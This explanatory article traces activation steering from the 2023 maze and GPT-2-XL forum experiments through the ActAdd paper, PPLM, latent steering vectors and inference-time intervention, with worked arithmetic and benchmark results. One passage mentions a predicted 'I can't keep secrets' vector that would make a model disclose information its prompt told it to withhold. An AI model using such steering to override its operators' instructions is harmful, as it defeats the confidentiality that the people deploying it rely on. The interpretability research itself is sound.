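# How activation steering spread from forum experiments to a standard method

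## What activation steering does and what it means for a method to spread

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. While the model processes text, the person running it adds a list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its internal state. This moves the output towards or away from some property, such as cheerfulness or honesty. In early 2023 a handful of researchers tried this on a network that solves mazes and then on GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and posted the results on an internet forum. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) turned the language-model work into a paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Three years later, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) opened *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* by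 calling steering "a key methodology" for controlling such models.

Activation steering went from forum experiments to a standard method partly because of the people and money involved, and partly because the operation needs little compute or tooling.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. GPT-2-XL uses vectors of 1,600 numbers and has 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next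 token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with each input, whereas the weights stay the same.

Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream, the running sum that a model's layers build up at each token position. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a component in layer 30 works from the original token vector plus everything the layers below have added. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a "shared communication channel" for the model's components.

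### The operation

In symbols, at a chosen layer and at chosen token positions:

h′ = h + c · v

Here h is the old activation, v is the steering vector (with the same number of entries as h), c is the coefficient, and h′ is the new activation, which the rest of the model uses. A positive c pushes the model towards the property, a negative c pushes it away, and c = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

The May 2023 forum post on GPT-2-XL explained the procedure with a toy model whose residual stream holds one number per token instead of GPT-2-XL's 1,600. The prompt is "I love dogs", and the aim is to make the model bring up weddings. GPT-2-XL puts an invisible start marker before any text, so the prompt has four positions: the marker, "I", "love" and "dogs".

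To get the "wedding" vector, you run the model on the word "wedding" alone and record the residual stream just before layer 6. In this toy example, the recorded values are −10 at the marker and 36 at "wedding", so the vector is (−10, 36). You then run the model on "I love dogs", stop just before layer 6, and add −10 at the marker and 36 at "I". This raises the value at "I" from 20 to 56, while "love" and "dogs" stay at 35 and 5. Layer 6 and the layers above it then run as usual. For a stronger push, you double the coefficient and add (−20, 72), which brings "I" to 92.

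Steering changes the model's next-word prediction even though it adds nothing at "dogs", the position from which the model predicts. Attention in the later layers at "dogs" draws on all the earlier positions, and one of those now contains the added "wedding" vector.

Most real uses add a step to the toy version. An activation recorded from one prompt contains much besides the topic, such as whatever the model computes for any very short text. Turner and colleagues therefore use a contrast pair, two prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest, and subtract one activation from the other. Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" cancels whatever the two prompts have in common. The activation at the start marker cancels exactly, because the marker comes first in both prompts and no earlier text can affect it.

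A single pair is still a tiny sample. "Love" and "Hate" differ in warmth, but also in spelling and in the phrases in which they usually turn up. Much later work averages over many examples and takes the difference in means, which Pham and colleagues define as the average activation on texts with the property minus the average on texts without it. In one of their experiments each average covers 128 prompts. Four invented activations, each with two numbers, are enough to do the sum by hand:

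- Two friendly texts give (4, 1) and (6, 3). Their average is (5, 2).
- Two unfriendly texts give (1, 2) and (3, 0). Their average is (2, 1).
- The steering vector is (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1).

Suppose a new text produces the activation (2, 2). With a coefficient of 2, the steered activation is (2, 2) + 2 · (3, 1) = (8, 4). A coefficient of −1 pushes the activation towards unfriendliness, to (−1, 1).

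The first friendly text minus the first unfriendly one is (3, −1), and the second pair gives (3, 3). The two differences agree on the first number but not the second, and their average is (3, 1). Braun's 2025 master's thesis at Tübingen, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors for 36 behaviours on one chat model and found that steering was more reliable where the individual differences pointed the same way.

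Practitioners also have to choose the layer, the token positions and the coefficient, mostly by trial and error. Turner and colleagues add a separate vector at each of the first few positions, as in the toy example. Others add the same vector at every position, including each new token the model writes. Coefficients do not carry over well from one setting to another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that the size of the residual stream grows exponentially through the layers of several models, so a vector that is large relative to the stream in an early layer can be small relative to it in a late one.

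### Why adding a vector could work at all

Most computer programs would fail if numbers were added to their memory halfway through a run. Transformers can keep working, and the usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network stores a concept as a direction in its activation space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The idea is older than transformers. In the early 2010s, researchers working with word vectors found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen".

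A later component typically reads the residual stream by multiplying each entry by a learned weight and summing, which in vector notation is r · h. After steering, the reading becomes r · h + c (r · v). The extra term does not depend on the text, so if concepts are directions, steering raises the reading of a component tuned to friendliness by nearly the same amount for any prompt. The amount varies slightly because the model rescales the stream before each reading. In the worked example, the reading of a component that uses only the first number would rise from 2 to 8.

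GPT-2-XL has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, but a model has to represent far more concepts than that. Pham and colleagues adopt the common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the directions overlap but interfere little because only a few concepts are active in any one text. This means that steering along one direction will usually affect some others.

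*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence that models represent many features as directions, including sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. It also lists exceptions. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some place the numbers they are adding on a spiral. The strong claim that every feature is a direction therefore looks false. The weak claim that some features are directions says so little that it is hard to test, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis.

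One of their examples shows how much the result depends on how the concept is defined. Researchers had trained a small transformer on moves from the board game Othello, then tried to recover the state of the board from the model's activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one direction. The probe was right 62 to 75 percent of the time when it classified stones as black or white, but its accuracy reached 99 percent when it classified them as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

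Theory only partly supports steering. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, within a simplified model of language, that training on next-token prediction favours linear representations. Lee and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only a network's last layer, while people usually steer in the middle layers. Steering therefore rests on a working assumption that has to be tested separately for each concept, model and layer.

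The geometry also suggests why strong pushes make a model less coherent. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the coefficient on two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and measured both the model's preference for the target concept and its ability to answer the request coherently. The preference rose steadily at first and then levelled off. Coherence was highest near a coefficient of zero and fell in both directions. The paper proposes that training confines activations to a certain region, and that a long enough push moves them outside it, where the later layers no longer decode them properly. This is still an assumption, but it fits the paper's curves closely. The same trade-off appeared when the researchers changed the model's weights, so it is not unique to steering.

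### Steering beside prompting and fine-tuning

The two familiar ways to change a model's behaviour are prompting, which gives the model instructions in words, and fine-tuning, which trains it further to change its weights.

| | Prompting | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input text | Activations during a run | The weights |
| Preparation | Writing an instruction | Running the model on example texts, as few as two | Training on a set of examples |
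| Access needed | A text box | The means to read and alter activations | The weights, or a training service from the developer |
| Duration | While the text stays in the model's context | While someone keeps adding the vector | Until someone restores the old weights |

Steering takes much less computation than fine-tuning. A difference in means requires only ordinary runs of the model and a subtraction, with no optimization. Xu and colleagues also count how many numbers each method alters. For a layer with 1,600 inputs and 1,600 outputs, their formulas give 1,600 numbers for a steering vector and 2,561,600 for fine-tuning the whole layer. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that alters fewer numbers, comes to 25,600 at a typical small setting. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner,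 Abdelnabi and colleagues report that steering adds almost no overhead at run time and that an operator can turn it on or off, or change its strength, for each request.

The difference in permanence depends partly on where the steering vector is stored. Many components of a transformer compute W h + b, where W is a table of weights and b, the bias, is a fixed vector that the component always adds. Adding c · v to the output at every position has the same effect as replacing b with b + c · v. Saving the model with this new bias therefore makes the steering permanent.

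Prompting is the closer rival, since it takes even less work and needs no special access. A prompt also works by changing activations, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats it as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token, whereas common steering methods apply the same strength to every token. In the paper's experiments, vectors whose strength varied this way did better than fixed-strength ones, but prompting still did better on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions.

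Of the rows in the table, access most affects who could adopt steering. A student or a hobbyist can read and alter every activation in an open-weight model, but if a developer keeps its model behind a paid interface, only the developer can do this, unless it sells steering as a service.

### Two routes, and what "standard" means

In decentralized spread, many groups choose to adopt a research method without a common plan, budget or manager. Such a method would probably acquire several names and many variants, with nobody in charge of checking that they work. In centrally resourced scaling, one organization chooses a method and gives it staff and compute. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a very large learned set, grew mainly this way. Their directions can also serve as steering vectors.

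Some of the difference comes from the methods themselves. A contrast pair takes two runs of a model, while a sparse autoencoder is a second network that must be trained before use. A method usually needs a sponsor to spread if it is expensive to use. The routes also overlap, because groups that look separate on a title page may share a funder, a training programme or an adviser, and outsiders may use what a company paid to develop.

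Counting papers does not settle whether a method has become standard. Wehner and colleagues note that more than 100 papers in their field had come out within a single year, but a hundred papers that each propose a new variant show interest more than use, and many could come from one circle. Three other signs are more telling:

- **Use by people unconnected with the originators.** They took no part in the first experiments, did not work with those who did, and use steering for purposes of their own.
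- **Ready-made software.** A newcomer can install a package and steer a model without writing the code that reads and alters activations.
- **Use in developers' own reports.** Companies that build large models employ steering when they test those models, and publish the results under their own names.

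## The forum experiments of 2023: a maze-solving network and GPT-2-XL

The forum experiments began in January 2023 with a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had spent much of the previous year on shard theory, the idea that a trained network has many small goals, each active in certain situations, rather than one overall goal. He grew tired of arguing for the idea online and turned to experiments. Andrew Critch, another researcher, had told him that people would take his theories seriously once he could do something with a network that they could not.

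Shard theory makes the testable prediction that editing a network's activations should change the goal it pursues, without retraining. The weights hold everything the network can do. The activations reflect the situation it is in, so if its goal depends on the situation, that goal should show up in them.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Turner tried this on a 3.7-million-weight convolutional network, a type designed for images. At each square of a maze, the network computes a probability for each direction the mouse could move. A piece of cheese and the top-right corner both attract the mouse.

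Turner ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. He called the difference the cheese vector. When he subtracted this vector from the network's activations during a run, the mouse behaved as if the maze had no cheese. The top-right vector came from a similar comparison, between a maze with a path extended to the top-right corner and the same maze without the extension. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner.

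Reversing the sign of a steering vector did not reverse its effect in the maze-solving network. Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing, perhaps because the network was already responding to visible cheese about as strongly as it could. Subtracting the top-right vector did not drive the mouse away from the corner, and doubling the coefficient when adding it did not strengthen the pull.

In other respects the vectors generalized. A vector that Turner and his collaborators computed with the mouse in one position also worked when the mouse was elsewhere in the maze, and largely worked in other mazes. The cheese vector also worked on several maze networks from other training runs. When the team applied both vectors at once, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner.

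The cheese vector also helped the team find out how the network worked. The activations of a convolutional layer form a stack of grids, called channels. At the layer where the cheese vector had the most effect, the team found channels that tracked the position of the cheese. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze.

The team published the maze results on 11 and 31 March 2023 on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, where people who work on AI safety post and debate research. A small game-playing network is weak evidence about language models, and in January Turner had seen the cheese vector work on only a few mazes. He still wrote down a 60 percent probability that the technique would be a big deal for language models.

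### The recipe for GPT-2-XL

On 13 May 2023 Turner and four others posted the language-model version. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code and produced the quantitative results, David Udell did much of the writing, Lisa Thiergart worked on where in the text to add the vector, and Ulisse Mini handled the infrastructure. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity, supported the work. The team's early name for the method was "algebraic value editing". One reader found this pretentious, arguing that nobody knows what a model's values are, and Turner replied that he had dropped the name for that reason. The post calls the technique activation addition and the wider practice activation engineering.

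The team claimed to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations without using optimization to find them. Other researchers had added vectors in 2022, but had found them by optimization. A forum post of December 2022 had discussed causal directions, which are directions in a model's activations that change its output. Since computing a vector took only a couple of runs of the model, a researcher could try an idea, read the output and try another within minutes.

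A user of the method chooses two prompts, a layer and a coefficient. The main example uses "Love" and "Hate", layer 6 and a coefficient of 5. The two words differ in length, because GPT-2-XL's vocabulary has "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate". Without a correction, the vector at the last position would contain "ate" with nothing to balance it. The team therefore padded the shorter prompt with a space. With the prompt "I hate you because", the alignment looks like this:

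| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | start marker | I | hate | you | because |
| Added, times 5 | start marker | Love | space | | |
| Subtracted, times 5 | start marker | H | ate | | |

The start markers cancel, so the steering changes the stream directly only at "I" and "hate".

The team reported that subtracting a second prompt helped, even if that prompt was only a blank space, and that adding "Love" alone with a coefficient of 10 gave rather unloving text. The evidence that subtraction helped was weak. One reader compared "Love" alone with "Love" minus "Hate", both at coefficient 5, and judged the outputs without knowing which was which. "Love" alone gave the more loving text in 15 trials and "Love" minus "Hate" in 12. Each gave the more coherent text 13 times. Turner replied that the team's preference for subtraction came from early testing and that he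 had no experiment to cite.

Position had a clearer effect. For the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", the team added a wedding vector at the front, middle or end and generated 100 completions for each position. The completions averaged 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words respectively, but adding the vector at the end produced incoherent text. In a stronger version of the same test, the most probable words after "said" included "party", "ceremony" and "dress". A reader pointed out that these words would all follow naturally from "wedding", as if the prompt had ended there. The team guessed that a model needs some distance between the altered position and the one it predicts from.

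### What the steered model wrote, and how the team chose the examples

The post contains more than a dozen demonstrations, including several failures. Six of them give an idea of the range:

| Steering vector | Layer | Coefficient | Start of the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" minus "Hate" | 6 | 5 | "I hate you because" | A compliment |
| "Bush did 9/11 because" minus spaces | 23 | 1 | "Barack Obama was born in" | A secret CIA prison |
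| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus the same sentence with "France" | 24 | 10 | "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to" | The Vatican, Florence or the French Quarter |
| "Dragons live in Berkeley" minus "People live in Berkeley" | 15 | 4 | A remark about moving to Berkeley | A request for help with a dragon collection |
| "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" | 6 | 5 | "I want to kill you because" | Muddled English about the word "appelle" |
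| An instruction to follow "goose" with a special phrase, minus "I can say goose" | 10 | 7 | A sentence about birds in New York parks | Gibberish |

The French vector failed after about an hour of attempts. The goose vector, which tested whether steering could give a model a conditional rule, also failed. Steering could make the model mention some of a vector's content whatever the prompt, but the team found no way to make it follow an instruction like "when this happens, do that". Small changes also mattered for reasons nobody understood. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked well at layer 20, while the lower-case pair " anger" minus "calm" had little effect, even though the two vectors were similar in size.

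The team reported that for nearly every example in the post, they generated three completions and kept the best. For the opening example, they chose from 30 because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without jarring profanity. They wrote that three would have been enough if they had allowed profanity. Because of this selection, the examples show what the method can do on a good attempt, but not how often it works. The team also published the notebooks that produced the examples, so that readers could see the unselected output.

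The team also tested whether any large disturbance might have similar effects. They added random vectors of the same size as the anger vector at coefficient 1 and saw no clear change in the text. Random vectors ten times that size changed the content noticeably, but the text stayed as coherent as before. Across dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the model's next-word probabilities less than a random vector did, although only the anger vector made the text angry.

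Another worry was that steering might just be an indirect way of adding words to the prompt. To test this, the team took the difference between the initial token vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. The completions were no angrier than usual. A vector from just before layer 2 made some completions angrier, but its effect was weaker than the layer-20 vector's, even after the team scaled it up by about 2.9 times to match that vector's size. The layers in between evidently add something that matters for steering.

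At coefficient 10, the anger vector is already almost ten times as large as the residual stream it is added to, yet the model still wrote sensible sentences at 2,000. This is partly because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a fixed size before each attention and feed-forward step, so a huge vector overwhelms everything else at its own position without producing huge values elsewhere. A vector for constant talk about weddings, however, ruined the output at a coefficient of only 100, and the team could not explain why. One reader suggested that the two prompts behind it, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", are so close in meaning that their difference is an unnatural vector to add.

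### The wedding vector in numbers

To go beyond selected examples, the team measured perplexity, the standard score for how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gave the actual tokens of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ )

For each sentence, the researchers divided the steered model's perplexity by the normal model's, so a ratio below 1 means that steering made the sentence more probable. A useful wedding vector should push the ratio below 1 on sentences about weddings and leave it near 1 on everything else.

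The team asked GPT-4 to write one essay about trends in the wedding industry and another about the shipping industry, then split both into test sentences. They scored sentences rather than whole essays because steering alters only the first couple of positions, so a long text would have diluted the effect and hidden any damage. They left the first two positions out of the score because a steered model's predictions there are odd and the team never sampled from them.

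They then added the vector, "weddings" minus a space, before each of the 48 layers in turn. It improved predictions on wedding sentences at every layer except the first. Before layer 9, it also made the shipping sentences clearly less probable, which suggests that the model was producing wedding words everywhere. Between layers 10 and 17, it helped on wedding sentences without harming predictions on shipping sentences. At layer 16, the benefit increased with the coefficient up to about 3, and beyond that the model got worse. The team conceded that some of its showcase examples, which used higher coefficients, had probably degraded the model.

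The final comparison was with the word itself. The team put "weddings" in front of each sentence as ordinary text and measured the same ratios:

| | Steering at layer 16, coefficient 1 | "weddings" as text before the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Shipping sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

A ratio of 0.875 means that each token became about 14 percent more probable on average, since 1 / 0.875 is 1.14. The two methods hardly differ on the wedding sentences. On the shipping sentences, the extra word made each token about 12 percent less probable, while steering barely changed the probabilities.

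The test was meant to show that steering differs from inserting a word, and these figures support that claim. They are poor evidence that steering beats prompting. Nobody who wanted text about weddings would prompt with one bare word, as the team pointed out, and a proper instruction might have done much better. The layer also came from the range that had worked best on these same essays, which may slightly inflate the steering results.

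A second experiment gave less clear results. The team steered with the word "worst" and used Yelp reviews of a Las Vegas buffet restaurant, 100 each of positive, neutral and negative ones. Negative reviews gained the most probability, neutral ones less and positive ones least, as the team had hoped. But from about layer 4 onwards, all three kinds became more probable. The vector seems to have captured something about restaurant reviews in general as well as the negative opinion.

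### How readers joined in

Others could easily try the method using the post's Colab notebooks, which run in a web browser and reproduce the demonstrations, controls and measurements. The GPT-2-XL notebook required a paid account, but the notebook for the much smaller GPT-2-small did not. In July 2023 the team published a list of open problems, inviting people to "throw a million darts", and set up a Slack server for anyone who wanted to work on them.

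Readers had begun their own experiments before then. One of them partly solved the French problem in a very short notebook for GPT-2-small. They cut sentences into fragments, built versions that switched from English to French at different points, and derived 56 activation additions from them. The steered model continued an English paragraph about Detroit in text that looked like French but made little sense. GPT-2-small writes equally poor French when given a French prompt, so the steering probably worked as well as it could have. Turner repeated the experiment on GPT-2-XL and found that it worked with each addition scaled to 0.8 but not to 0.5. He estimated that at 0.8, more than 90 percent of the residual stream at the affected positions came from the additions, which made him more doubtful about the approach.

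Another reader built activation addition into a tool for studying agents in grid worlds and began systematically testing different coefficients. A reading group at Google DeepMind discussed the post, and one member asked why it was not available as a paper. The most enthusiastic commenter called the work the most impressive concrete achievement in AI alignment they had seen, and estimated that it had lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. Less than two weeks later, the same person decided that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots to follow instructions, had produced more impressive results.

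The critical replies concerned novelty. A machine-learning researcher who posts as Dan H asked how the method compared with task vectors, described in a December 2022 paper. To make a task vector, researchers fine-tune a model and subtract the old weights from the new ones, then add or subtract the difference. Another commenter argued that the two methods were versions of the same idea. The commenter said that averaging activations is much like taking one step of optimization, that a trick that works on activations usually works on weights too, and that researchers on image models had been doing such things for years.

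In a close precedent from 2016, a researcher computed a "smile vector" by averaging an image model's internal representations of smiling faces and subtracting the average for non-smiling faces. The women in his set of celebrity photographs smiled more often than the men, so the vector also made faces less masculine until he balanced the two groups. Any steering vector built from two sets of examples can pick up unintended traits in the same way, because whatever differs consistently between the sets ends up in the vector.

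Turner answered that task vectors require fine-tuning and activation addition does not. Another participant estimated that activation addition needed several orders of magnitude less data and computation. Dan H then asked whether it also performed worse, and his opponent agreed that a direct test, for instance on reducing toxic text, would be worth running. The critics were right that the arithmetic was old, but the post added evidence that it worked on a language model with a single pair of prompts, along with code that let others check this in an afternoon.

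Turner had listed predictions about editing a language model's activations and attached numbers to them. Another forum user, Martin Randall, turned them into questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on outcomes. The team resolved all but one of the questions in an appendix to the post. The remaining question, about larger models, was still open when Turner asked readers to trade on it. He reported that the method worked about as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model, as on GPT-2-XL, or slightly better, and that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, was harder to steer.

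In the post he also gave a 65 percent chance that a competent team could, within eight months of work, find an "I can't keep secrets" vector, which would make a model reveal information its prompt had told it to withhold, across a range of situations. He was less sure that the method was important, and said it might make only superficial changes to style. By October 2024 he thought his 60 percent bet from January 2023 had been vindicated, and cited Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that was steered so that it kept bringing up the bridge. That example supports the general idea of steering more than his particular method, because Anthropic took its vector from a sparse autoencoder. He also reported that an attempt to raise the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini model by steering had failed.

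### From forum post to paper

The five had already begun working with Gavin Leech of the University of Bristol on a conference paper. A preprint appeared in August 2023, and the forum post announcing it, *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, gave the method the short name ActAdd, which many later papers use. In *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) claimed that the method could control general properties of the output "without damaging the model's performance".

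Later versions replaced the GPT-4 essays with much larger tests. To repeat the wedding measurement, Turner and colleagues sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so that half of them contained a wedding word. Steering again lowered perplexity on wedding sentences and changed it little on the rest. At the best layer, more than 90 percent of steered completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 percent without steering.

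The October 2024 version also claimed state-of-the-art results on two tasks: making text less toxic and turning negative film reviews positive. The toxicity test used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead models to produce abusive language, and Google's Perspective tool scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 1. Steering lowered the average score of OPT, an open-weight model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112. The best competing method on the same model scored 0.122. On Meta's newer LLaMA-3, steering lowered the score from 0.114 to 0.108.

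Turner and colleagues took several of the rival scores in their comparison from other papers. Two of the rival methods had run on versions of GPT-2 instead of OPT, so differences in the scores could partly reflect the models used.

In a later text, the paper's abstract states that the method "does not achieve SOTA", the field's abbreviation for state of the art. This time Turner and colleagues ran every method on the same LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion weights and doubled the number of toxicity prompts to 2,000. They also added a second source of hostile text, posts from /pol/, a notoriously abusive message board. "Love" minus "Hate" at layer 6, with a coefficient of 3, gave the following results, where disfluency is the perplexity of the output and lower numbers are better throughout:

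| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Disfluency | Toxicity, /pol/ | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| Activation addition | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
| Best rival | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.205 | 18.7 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, activation addition cut toxicity by 20 percent, compared with 29 percent for the best competing method. On the message board data, it cut toxicity by 6 percent, compared with 37 percent, which placed it last of the six methods, and it more than doubled disfluency. The best competing method was a form of language model arithmetic, which combines the predictions of several models and also needs a trained classifier. It therefore takes far more preparation than activation addition, which only subtracts the activations for one word from those for another.

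The results for sentiment were similar. Steering turned positive reviews negative 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the unsteered model, 26.5 percent for prompting and 47.1 percent for the best competing method. It turned negative reviews positive 34.9 percent of the time, compared with 20.0, 24.6 and 45.9 percent respectively. Steering worked more often than prompting in both directions but produced much less fluent text, with a perplexity of about 29 against 18.

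Turner and colleagues say they retreated partly because stronger methods had come out since their first tests, and partly because they had made their own tests more uniform. They also weakened their claim about side effects, from control "while preserving performance on off-target tasks" in the October 2024 abstract to only "sometimes preserving" it in the later one. In a general-knowledge test on 29,774 sentences, steering still had a negligible effect on facts unrelated to the vector. But they had not examined how steering affects a model's reasoning, and they doubted that it could teach a model a new skill.

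Their toxicity tables do not include the comparison with task vectors that Dan H had asked for in May 2023. Leech's website labels the later text as the version for ICLR 2025, a major peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, and lists the paper as a preprint.

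## University work: inference-time intervention and representation engineering

Earlier research supported the readers who told the forum team in May 2023 that its arithmetic was old. Researchers had been adding and subtracting word vectors since the early 2010s, and the "smile vector" of 2016 did for an image model roughly what "Love" minus "Hate" did for GPT-2-XL. From 2019 onwards, people at companies, research institutes and universities also steered language models by altering their activations. Their methods needed far more computation than a subtraction, but the idea and the name "steering vector" had been published before Turner's team started working on the maze network.

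### Steering by gradient, 2019 to 2022

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a mid-sized GPT-2 using a small second model that scored how well a text fitted a topic or sentiment. For a topic such as space or religion, the second model was just a list of words, and the score was the total probability that GPT-2 gave to those words coming next. For sentiment, it was a one-layer classifier the group trained on film reviews. Six of the eight researchers worked at Uber's AI laboratory, and the other two at Caltech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

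The method repeats three steps for every new token:

1. GPT-2 processes the text so far, and the second model scores the result.
2. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how each number affects a score, shows how to change the activations stored for earlier tokens so that the score rises. The method nudges them that way 3 to 10 times. A second term in the calculation keeps the output close to what GPT-2 would have written anyway.
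3. GPT-2 recomputes its next-word probabilities from the altered activations and picks a word.

A strength setting controls the size of the nudges, and a value of zero restores the original model. Human annotators judged 11.1 percent of plain GPT-2's passages to be on the intended topic. Altering the activations raised this to 46.9 percent, and also generating several passages and keeping the best-scoring one raised it to 51.7 percent. With both methods combined, fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.52 on a scale of 1 to 5. Steering sentiment reduced fluency more. Without the extra selection, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 39.6 percent, but fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79.

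Dathathri and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which raised the probabilities of the listed words directly without changing the activations. It put 35.7 percent of passages on topic, against 47.8 percent for their own method. Raising probabilities directly can only promote words on the list, while changing the activations also promotes related words. For example, a passage steered towards science mentioned a "question" and "philosophers" before it reached any listed word. The forum team later made a similar argument when it compared its wedding vector with the word "weddings" alone.

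The method had both publicity and software. Hugging Face, which runs the main library of open models, helped build a demonstration and add the method's code to its own. But every token took several backward passes and every new property needed its own scorer, which probably limited how many people tried it casually.

The name "steering vectors" came three years later, from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. Two of them worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the third at a company, Arrive Bio. They asked whether, for any sentence they chose, they could find a vector that would make GPT-2 write it when added to the model's activations. For each sentence, they started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the optimization method also used to train networks, to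 make the sentence as probable as possible while keeping the model's weights fixed.

The method worked almost perfectly on the smallest GPT-2. The group tested it on 64 sentences each from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, and scored the output by its overlap with the target, with 100 meaning identical text. At layer 6 of 12, adding the vector at the first position alone scored 99.8, and adding it at every position scored 100. Adding it at every position scored only 34 before the first layer and 7 just before the output. Later work, including the forum team's, also found that steering works best in the middle of the network.

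Subramani and colleagues then used a method close to a modern difference in means. They averaged the steering vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews and of 100 negative ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference, scaled by a coefficient λ, to the steering vector of a new sentence could flip its sentiment. At λ = 1 "the desserts were very bland" came out unchanged, and at 1.5 it became "the desserts were very tasty". In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Even with 10 examples per group, the method was competitive with models built for the task, although methods borrowed from machine translation did much better.

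By May 2022 a published paper had the name, the coefficient and the subtraction of averages, but its method still needed a separate optimization for every sentence that went into an average. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), an intermediate version of the forum team's paper, credits the 2022 paper with pioneering activation engineering and calls the Uber method "an early antecedent".

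### Probing attention heads for the truth

In June 2023, less than a month after the GPT-2-XL post, Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard (2023) published *Inference-Time Intervention*, which described a steering method that needed no gradient descent on the vector itself. They wanted to make models from Meta's LLaMA family more truthful, and they tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what medieval scholars believed about the shape of the Earth.

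The method acts on attention heads rather than on the whole residual stream. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work side by side, each with its own way of looking back at earlier tokens. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on questions joined to answers that people have labelled true or false, and record the output of every head at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. The best probes were right about 83 percent of the time, while the answers that the model generated itself were right only about 30 percent of the time.
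3. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and leave the others alone.
4. For each of these heads, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones, and rescale the difference to length 1. Call the result θ.
5. While the model writes, add a multiple of θ to the head's output at every token.

In symbols, the output a of a chosen head becomes

a′ = a + α · σ · θ

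where σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, a measure of how much it normally varies in that direction, and α is the strength. With σ = 0.2 and the α of 15 that the group used, each head's output moves by 3. That is a big push, since a quantity that follows a bell curve almost never strays more than four standard deviations from its average. It reaches only 48 heads, though, and everything else in the network runs as usual. A layer multiplies its heads' outputs by fixed weights before adding them to the stream, so all the shifts in one layer amount to a single constant vector. Inference-time intervention is therefore activation addition at several layers at once, with vectors that only the selected heads could have written.

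On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, the intervention raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Truthfulness alone was not enough because the test counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could score perfectly by refusing to answer. The main drawback is that as α grows, the model avoids more falsehoods but answers fewer questions, and Li and colleagues had to tune the strength to balance the two. The intervention adds almost no computation because the shift is the same for every input. It used roughly 300 labelled question-and-answer pairs.

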